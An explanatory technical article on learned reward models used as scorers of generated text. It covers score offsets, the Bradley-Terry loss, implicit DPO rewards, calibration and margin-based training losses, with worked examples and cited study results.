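# Learned reward and value models as evaluators of generated text, and how to compare their scores

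## What a learned scorer is and what its number can mean

A learned scorer is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track the response's quality. The prompt is the input that a user or a program gives to a language model, such as a question, an instruction or an article to summarise. The response is the text that the language model produces, and that model is called the generator. Quality might mean correctness, safety, fluency or just whatever people tend to prefer, depending on the scorer's training data. Developers rely on scorers mostly because human readers cannot grade millions of responses and most prompts have no answer key that a program could check.

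Two research communities build these models under different names. People who work on machine translation and summarisation call them evaluation metrics and use them to monitor how well a system performs. People who train chatbots call them reward models and use the scores as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm adjusts the generator so that its responses earn higher scores. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that both groups are doing the same task, since both want a model that takes in generated content and outputs a measure of how good it is. Researchers tested BLEURT, a metric from 2020, in an annual competition for translation metrics and a year later tried it as a reward model. Such crossovers are rare, and fewer than a tenth of citations go from one field to the other. The word "scorer" covers both kinds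 of model.

### From a language model to a single number

Most current scorers are modified language models. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, that encodes the text so far. In a generator, the last layer turns the hidden state into one value for every token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and those values determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a scorer, developers replace that layer with one that produces a single number. The paper on Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) chat models describes this swap and reports that the reward model's architecture is otherwise identical to that of the pretrained language model.

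The new layer, usually called the reward head, is in most cases a plain weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, after the model has processed the prompt and the whole response. The weights w form a list of the same length as h, and b is a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two public reward models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes, h has 4,096 entries. The head computes the score by multiplying each entry by its weight, adding up the products, and adding b. Training sets the weights and usually adjusts the network below the head too.

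The formula does not limit r to any range, so a score can be −7, 0.03 or 12, and none of these is good or bad by itself. The term b adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change which of two responses scores higher. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for removing a reward model's unwanted tendency to reward things like length or a confident tone, therefore edits w and leaves b unchanged.

The way the scorer is trained makes the constant matter even less. A typical reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. The loss, which training tries to minimize, comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It depends on the two scores only through the score gap, which is the difference between one scorer's scores for two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves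 the predicted preferences unchanged (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The constant can also differ between prompts, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a chemistry question and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to a request for a poem would leave the training loss unchanged. A constant added to all scores for a prompt is an offset, and it doesn't change the gaps between those scores. Pairwise training therefore gives no reason to think that a 4 on the chemistry question means the same thing as a 4 on the poem.

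*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "scalar collapse" among the limitations of these models. A response can be safe but unhelpful, and the scorer has to trade one quality against the other to produce a single number, so two responses with equal scores may have quite different faults.

### Three uses of a score

The simplest use of a learned scorer is to choose among responses to one prompt. Best-of-N sampling does this without changing the generator. The generator produces N responses, the scorer scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

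A second use is comparing two generators. Both answer the same set of test prompts, the scorer scores every response, and the evaluator compares the average scores. The difference between them is the system-level difference. RLHF roughly fits here too, because its algorithms use how far a response's score is above or below a typical score, so both the direction and the size of the difference affect training.

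The third use is accepting or rejecting a text. A support chatbot might send its reply only if the score is at least 3, and otherwise pass the customer to a human.

Each of these requires more of the score than the one before. Suppose generators A and B each answer three prompts. The table gives one scorer's scores, their base-2 logarithms, and the original scores with 2 subtracted on the first prompt and 2 added on the third.

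| Prompt | A, original | B, original | A, logarithm | B, logarithm | A, offset | B, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 3.67 |

All three versions pick A's response on the first two prompts and B's on the third, so they are interchangeable for choosing a response. Choosing depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt, so any transformation that preserves this order leaves the choice unchanged.

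For comparing generators, the logarithm is not harmless at all. On the original scores B leads by a third of a point, thanks to its one big win on prompt 3. On the logarithms A leads by a third of a point, because taking logarithms shrinks that win more than it shrinks the others. No pair has changed places, yet the verdict on the two generators has reversed. So an average is informative only if the differences mean something, that is, if a gap of 6 really does represent twice the improvement of a gap of 3. The offsets, by contrast, do no damage here. Each prompt contributes its offset once to A's average and once to B's, and in the difference they cancel. (They cancel only because A and B answered the same prompts. Had each generator faced its own test set, the offsets would have gone straight into the result.)

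The offsets change which responses pass a threshold. With a cut-off of 3, the original scores accept A's responses to prompts 1 and 2 and B's response to prompt 3. The offset scores reject A's response to prompt 1 and accept A's response to prompt 3 instead. The gaps between scores for the same prompt and the training loss are unchanged, so no amount of ordinary comparison data could show which version is right. A threshold works only if a given score means the same thing for every prompt.

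Thresholds can also be implicit in procedures that seem only to pick the best responses. One way to improve a generator is to train it further on its own best responses, and Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the top response for each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Taking the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best score is only 0.6. Adding 0.3 to all of the fifth prompt's scores doesn't change the first selection, but the second then includes two responses from the fifth prompt and none from the first. The fifth prompt's original scores may be lower because its responses are worse or because the scorer gives that prompt lower scores regardless of quality, and a scorer trained only on pairs cannot distinguish the two cases.

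### What high accuracy leaves open

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of how good a scorer is, is the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way as the reference labels. If human readers preferred A on the first two prompts above and B on the third, all three versions of the scores have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. Random guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by requiring the scorer to put one correct response above three incorrect ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, but it still tests only the order of the scores.

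Part of the benchmark also tests the gaps between scores. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A scorer that puts "red" far above "green" does badly, even if both score above every wrong answer. This test is useful, but it can't detect offsets, because adding the same constant to every score for a question leaves the gaps unchanged.

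Nadaf's measurements show that reward models with similar accuracy can produce score gaps of very different sizes. The two models in that study, Skywork and ArmoRM, had accuracies of 93.5% and 94.2% on a small diagnostic set of preference pairs. On a separate set of pairs about helpfulness, the average size of the score gap was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. A gap of 0.5 would be negligible for Skywork but very large for ArmoRM. A raw gap can therefore only be judged large or small relative to its own scorer's scale, and averaging the two models' raw scores would produce a ranking determined almost entirely by Skywork.

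Reward models differ in the overall level of their scores as well as in the gaps between them. *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of the benchmark above, recorded the scores of dozens of models on the same data. Some of these models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator directly on preference pairs so that the probabilities it assigns to a text can also serve as a score. Their scores were all large negative numbers because each was a sum of log-probabilities over the whole response. Models with an ordinary reward head should in principle produce scores centred near 0 with a spread of about 1, which suits reinforcement learning, but *RewardBench* found that they normally don't. Developers can correct some of this by centring, which means subtracting a running average from the scores. When the average is taken over many prompts, this removes a constant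 shared by all the prompts but not the offsets that differ between them.

### What a threshold would need

One way to give absolute scores meaning is to convert them into probabilities, such as the probability that a response is correct. These probabilities should be judged by their calibration, which is how closely they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the responses that get a 0.8 should be correct. "Calibration" also refers to the procedure that brings about this match. A raw reward score is not a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that systems that use scores to route queries or block unsafe output need a calibration layer on top of the reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that it is hard to set a reliable cut-off because the scores reflect only relative preference.

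Best-of-N has the same problem when all N responses are poor. It still returns the highest-scoring one, and the score doesn't show that the response is poor. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace the problem to the labelling, because an annotator who must pick one of two bad answers leaves no record that both were bad. They add an outside option, the choice to reject all the responses offered, and fix its score at zero for every prompt. A response's score is then positive if it exceeds the annotators' standard for that prompt and negative if it falls short. In their experiments, ordinary best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1. A version that waited to answer until a response scored above a calibrated threshold reduced such failures by 70%.

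This is a very direct way to fix the offset, but it depends on labels that most pairwise datasets lack. Even when these labels are collected, they may be discarded. For example, annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither response was valid, but those examples were excluded during preprocessing.

### The main designs

The designs differ mainly in what the score is trained to represent. Pairwise reward models learn from which of two responses people preferred, so the meaningful quantity is the difference between scores. Margin-trained models also learn to give a larger difference when the preference was stronger, while ordinal models assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. Value models predict the expected final reward if a given generator continues from a partial response, so their score depends on that generator as well as the text. Process reward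 models rate each intermediate step of a response, and some are value models.

Energy-based scorers return an unnormalised measure of how badly a text fits its prompt, so lower numbers mean better fits. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method, in which the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The reward with its sign flipped is therefore an energy.

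Judges are language models that write out a verdict, a rating or a ranking. Surveys generally class them as generative reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes these from "discriminative" reward models, which output only a number, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds a third, "implicit" family. A judge that only names the better of two responses does not indicate how much better that response is.

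## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

The loss used to train a typical reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From a preference to a loss

Suppose that each response to a prompt x has a fixed quality r, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it. An annotator then prefers response A to response B when

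r(x, A) + bias on A > r(x, B) + bias on B

or, after moving the terms around, when the bias on B minus the bias on A is smaller than r(x, A) − r(x, B). The biases vary from one annotator to the next, so the share of annotators who prefer A depends on how the bias differences are distributed. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that if they follow the standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

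P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, but nothing about human judgment requires this particular function. Using a normal distribution instead of a logistic one gives the older Thurstone model, whose curve has nearly the same shape. The logistic version became more common partly because its mathematics is easier.

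Training then uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Write y_w for the response that the annotator preferred and y_l for the other one. The model gives this choice the probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so the loss over n pairs is

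L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A pair with a score gap of 0 contributes 0.69 to the sum, a gap of 3 in the right direction contributes 0.05, and a gap of 3 in the wrong direction contributes 3.05. The slope of the loss at a given gap is −σ(−gap), so pairs that the scorer gets badly wrong affect training the most, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide gap have almost no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

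Bradley and Terry's method estimated one strength per competitor from many matches. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, still uses this approach. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and 1.7 million votes, or more than 26,000 matches per model. In a preference dataset, by contrast, each response usually appears in a single comparison, which is far too little data to estimate a separate score for every response. A reward model therefore computes the score from the hidden state, so that what it learns from one pair also applies to other texts with similar hidden states. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons, the score differences of such a network converge to the true quality differences.

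### Why the offset stays free

The convergence result covers gaps and not the scores themselves, because the loss ignores offsets. In symbols, let c be any function of the prompt and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For every training pair,

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = [r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Each term of L is therefore the same for both scorers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards also lead RLHF to the same optimal generator, so the offset is harmless there in principle.

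One network computes all the scores, so in practice the offsets are not random. A feature of the hidden state that marks a good answer to one prompt probably does so for other prompts too, so a prompt with mostly good responses should tend to get higher scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much raw scores indicate about the quality of responses across prompts. They took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the highest-scoring 30% of all responses. With six public reward models, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

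They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This removes the arbitrary offset, but also any real difference in average quality between prompts. It doesn't change the order within each prompt. Selection got worse for all six models. The three trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. So the pairwise models' scores held a good deal of information about differences between prompts, even though their training loss didn't require it.

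That information is not reliable enough for a fixed cut-off. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly differ between prompts on average, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also set a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. When they applied it to HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may come from better responses in HelpSteer2, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

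### Labels that connect prompts

One remedy is to compare responses to different prompts. For example, an annotator sees an answer to a chemistry question and a poem written on request, along with their prompts, and judges which response better fulfills its prompt. The score gap is then r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂). Adding c(x) to each score changes the gap by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the two offsets cancel only if they are equal. If such comparisons link all the prompts, the scores are determined up to a single constant shared by every prompt.

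Sun and colleagues also favour cross-prompt comparisons because the labels should be more accurate. When one generator writes two responses to the same prompt, they are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. In one of the paper's worked examples, annotators label only 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and the paper proves that this improves label accuracy for a broad family of symmetric, single-peaked quality distributions.

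The experiments used six generators, two datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and 40,000 labels per run. The researchers tested each reward model by using it to select the best of 500 responses. Cross-prompt labels gave better reward models than same-prompt labels. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

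In these experiments, though, an existing reward model with simulated errors supplied the labels instead of people, and it also judged the results. The model can compare a poem with a chemistry answer by subtracting their scores, and any offsets in its own scores are treated as correct. A person may find that comparison strange or impossible. The test also measured choices within a prompt, so it does not show that cross-prompt training produces scores that people would accept as comparable.

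Ratings can also determine the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of two small Qwen3 models on the same groups of four rated responses. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the differences between its responses. A second received the averages shuffled across prompts, and a third learned only the differences. With the larger model (1.7 billion parameters), training on the correct averages raised the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points over training on differences alone. The differences-only version had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing between the two by pairwise accuracy would have favored the one that selected lower-rated responses.

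### Reading a gap as a probability

Score gaps have no such problem with offsets, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a definite unit. Solving it for the gap gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log [P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that an annotator prefers A. The right-hand side is the log-odds of that preference. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, proves that the best possible scorer has exactly these gaps, provided that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the true reward.

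Trained reward models often produce score gaps too large to take literally. Nadaf measured an average gap of 6.4 for Skywork on helpfulness pairs, which would mean that people prefer the higher-scored response 99.8% of the time. People rarely agree that closely. When Rafailov and colleagues asked several people to compare summaries, any two raters agreed on average 65% of the time for one pair of systems and 87% for another. If all the comparisons between the same two systems were equally hard, those rates would correspond to score gaps of about 1.2 and 2.6.

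Overfitting can inflate the gap between two responses' scores. If ten annotators judge a pair and seven prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(7/3), or 0.85. If only one annotator judges it, as is typical, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. A large network can usually order nearly all its training pairs correctly, and training can then lower the loss by widening every gap. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified case that training drives the loss to zero, which requires the gaps to grow without limit. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on when the developers stopped training.

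Label noise has the opposite effect. Suppose annotators label a pair correctly with probability σ(k · d), where d is the true quality difference and k is their skill. The fitted gap is then k · d, so with k = 0.5 a true difference of 2 appears as a gap of 1. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, k ranged from 0.5 to 10, and the error rate fell from 38% to 5%. The fitted gap between the same two responses could therefore differ by a factor of twenty, depending on who labelled the data.

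A scorer can also order responses well without using log-odds of this kind. Sun and colleagues dropped the pairs and trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won or lost its comparison. Its score reflects a response's chance of beating a random opponent rather than a particular one. The classifier performed better than the Bradley-Terry model when many labels were wrong, but worse when fewer than 10% were.

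Annotators' skill can also vary from pair to pair. They easily spot an incoherent answer but may miss the flaw in a fluent, subtly misleading one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close in quality from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Votes alone cannot separate the two cases, because both produce votes near 50–50 and the Bradley-Terry fit gives both a score gap near zero. Even when the researcher knows how attentive the annotators are, halving their attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find the better response.

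### Preferences that no score can represent

If annotators were equally skilled at judging every pair, their skill would only rescale the gaps between scores. When their skill varies from pair to pair, the fitted scores can rank responses in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. The majority is right on every pair, but maximum likelihood on equal numbers of the three comparisons gives A a score of about 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. B's wins over C raise its score more than its losses to A lower it, and more votes in the same proportions would not change the ranking.

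The fit fails because no three scores match these votes. Score gaps around any loop must add up to zero:

[r(x, A) − r(x, B)] + [r(x, B) − r(x, C)] + [r(x, C) − r(x, A)] = 0

Xing proves that scores matching the votes exist if and only if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. In the example, the log-odds are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which sum to 2.0, so no scores match the votes.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scalar scores can represent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, and any scorer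 that does rank them gets at least one majority wrong. A model that reads both responses together and predicts the preference directly can represent the cycle, but it doesn't produce a score for a single response.

It is less clear how much this matters in real data. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models and found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, so the excess was small, though statistically significant (p = 0.008). The analysis also compared whole language models and pooled votes over many prompts and people, which can itself create cycles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often three responses to one prompt form a cycle.

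### The same loss without a reward head

Razin and colleagues use the term explicit reward model for the kind of scorer described so far, which computes its score with a reward head. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same loss can use a generator's own probabilities instead of a reward head, which is the idea behind DPO.

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the original generator, the reference model, gives to response y. RLHF looks for a new generator π that earns high rewards without moving too far from the reference:

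maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average E is over responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical, and the positive number β sets the price of moving away. Written out for one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

with the sum running over all possible responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

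Σ π(y|x) · [log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

The bracket equals the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. In general it doesn't, so the next step divides it by its own sum, Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_best) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the minimum is at π = π_best. Taking logarithms in the definition of π_best and solving for the reward gives

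r(x, y) = β · log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) exactly would mean adding up a term for every text that the generator could possibly write. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so β · log Z(x) is an offset, and it cancels in the score gap:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · log(π_best(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β · log(π_best(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))

DPO replaces π_best with the generator it is training and inserts this gap into the loss L. After training, β · log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A from −45 to −40 and lowers that of B from −50 to −52. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.2, and the gap of 0.7 predicts that 67% of annotators prefer A.

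The implicit form fixes the offset, but the zero point depends on the reference model rather than on quality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all the rewards that differ only by an offset, exactly one has the implicit form, the one with Z(x) = 1 for every prompt. If the true rewards of the only two possible responses are 10 and 8 on one prompt and 1 and −1 on another, and the reference model assigns equal probability to the two responses on each prompt, the implicit rewards are the same on both prompts. An implicit reward of 0 therefore means that training left the response's probability unchanged, whether or not the response is good.

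The unit of the score is also partly a convention. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, leaves out β when it scores DPO models, which keeps every ranking but makes each gap ten times as large if β was 0.1. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a partial response can be scored by adding up only the tokens so far. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that when implicit models learn from the correctness of whole responses, training fits only the total and doesn't directly test these partial sums.

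### Why implicit reward models stumble on new wording

An explicit and an implicit reward model can share the same base model, data and loss, but several groups had found that implicit models rank unseen responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues tried to explain why.

One existing explanation was that the task is harder for an implicit model, because raising the reward of a correct answer also means raising the probability of writing it, and for many problems finding an answer is harder than checking one. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can check answers without being able to generate them. It can score every correct response δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one in a trillion chance of producing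 a correct answer, the trained model would still almost never produce one.

Researchers tested whether implicit reward models are held back by a need to generate the answers they score. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model, both built on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new networks, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%, although the implicit model did not generate a single valid route. So, at least on this task, the implicit model did not need to be able to generate valid routes to recognize them.

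Their own explanation comes from following one training step and asking how it changes the score of some other response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that the hidden states stay fixed and that training adjusts only the last layer. For an explicit model the change is then

change in score = η · g · h_new · (h_w − h_l)

where η is the learning rate and g is σ(−gap) for the training pair, the same factor as in the slope of the loss. The vectors h_new, h_w and h_l are the hidden states of the other response, the preferred response and the rejected one. The score rises if the other response's hidden state lies closer in direction to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. The actual words matter only through the hidden states, and these largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should benefit along with it.

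For an implicit reward model, the change in a response's score during training is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from that response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when a token matches one in the preferred response. It can be negative when the two differ, most likely when either token would have fitted in the other's place. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely takes probability away from alternatives such as "sure". Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

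The assumption of fixed hidden states is a simplification, since developers usually train the whole network. Razin and colleagues note that without this assumption the same terms remain, alongside others that are hard to interpret. They trained all the parameters in their experiments to test whether the prediction still held.

In the first of these experiments, the prompts came from the Persona dataset and asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they marked as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on four small language models. Both kinds were right every time on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit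 models preferred disagreement far more often than chance would explain. The test was very severe because the training data contained only eight distinct responses.

The larger study used six models with one to eight billion parameters and more realistic data. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, and the other on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. The token-level tests kept the subject and changed the wording, for instance by paraphrasing the chat responses or translating them into French or Spanish. The domain tests used mathematics and code for the models trained on chat, and chat and code for those trained on mathematics. The last two columns of the table give the average size of the score gap, divided by the standard deviation of each model's scores.

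| Training data | Test | Explicit, accuracy | Implicit, accuracy | Explicit, gap | Implicit, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
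| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

On new wording, the implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones in both settings, as the theory predicts, and after training on mathematics their accuracy fell nearly to chance. On reworded chat responses, the explicit models lost almost nine points and the implicit models about four, though the implicit models had started more than ten points lower. The explicit models lost their advantage when the domain changed. Implicit models trained on chat beat explicit ones by ten points on mathematics and code, and after training on mathematics both kinds were close to chance. Razin and colleagues do not explain the ten-point lead and leave it to future work. They ruled out two other possible causes of the implicit models' weakness: the use of hidden states from the middle of a response and the subtraction of the reference model's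 log-probability.

The gaps had to be divided by the standard deviation because the two kinds of score have different units. One is a weighted sum of hidden-state entries, and the other is a log-ratio over a whole text multiplied by a chosen β. After the division, a gap of 1 means one standard deviation of that model's scores on that test set, so it can no longer be read as log-odds. The explicit models have larger gaps throughout. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found larger gaps useful for reinforcement learning, but the measure uses only the size of each gap, so a wrong ranking raises it as much as a correct one with the same gap. In the shift from chat to mathematics and code, the explicit models had larger gaps and lower accuracy.

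## Training with margins and graded preferences

A binary label records which response an annotator preferred, but not by how much. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to grade each preference as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". One annotator rated an explanation of photosynthesis slightly better than another because of its formatting and a few extra facts. Another annotator rated a list of ways to increase oxygen emissions much better than another list, which ignored an instruction about lower-case letters and contained false claims. With binary labels, the plain Bradley-Terry loss gives these two pairs the same weight and the same target.

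Collecting more votes on each pair would not fully replace the grades, because the share of votes measures how much annotators agree, not how much better one response is. Twenty annotators might all prefer A because B has one spelling mistake. The Bradley-Terry gap would then be very large, even though the difference in quality is trivial.

Grades are noisy, though. The raw grades in HelpSteer2-Preference agreed at 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero. Agreement rose to 0.88 on the remaining 7,118 pairs, but removing outliers raises agreement almost by definition.

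### Hinge, additive and scaled losses

Let Δr be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, and let m be a number that stands for the strength of the preference. Three losses use m in different ways:

Hinge: max(0, m − Δr)

Additive margin: −log σ(Δr − m)

Scaled: −m · log σ(Δr)

The hinge loss falls linearly until the gap reaches m and is zero after that. The additive loss is the plain loss shifted to the right by m, so its value at a gap of exactly m is 0.69, the same as the plain loss at a gap of zero. *Llama 2* introduced the additive loss for reward models in 2023 and tested two sets of margins for its four grades, one of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the other of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, in which a pair with m = 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair with m = 1.

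The table gives their worked values for the plain, additive and scaled losses. The hinge values follow from the formula.

| Gap Δr | m | Plain | Additive | Scaled | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.313 | 2.127 | 1.313 | 2 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 | 6 |

In the third row, the additive loss is 2.127 even though the scorer already orders the pair correctly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues object to this, suggesting that such a high loss could move training away from correct predictions. But training follows the slope of the loss, and the loss for that pair always falls as the gap widens. The additive and scaled losses also have nearly equal slopes there, at −0.88 and −0.81.

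The two losses differ more when the score gap is large in either direction. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 3, the slopes are −0.50 for the additive loss and −0.14 for the scaled loss, so the additive loss keeps widening gaps that are already large. At a gap of −3, the slopes are −1.00 and −2.86, so the scaled loss corrects serious mistakes more strongly. The scaled loss also gives less weight to slight preferences, where annotators make more errors.

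### Which loss trains the better scorer

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one scorer with each loss, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, the plain and additive losses both reached 91.5% and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. Compared with the plain loss, the additive loss raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%. When the researchers started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the plain loss reached 92.7%, the additive loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%. They picked the best checkpoint of each run by its RewardBench score, so some of these differences may come from selection.

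Later comparisons don't show a clear winner. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on two graded datasets and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another set of preference pairs. The scaled loss did better than the additive one in five of six settings on RewardBench, but the additive loss did better in four of six on RM-Bench.

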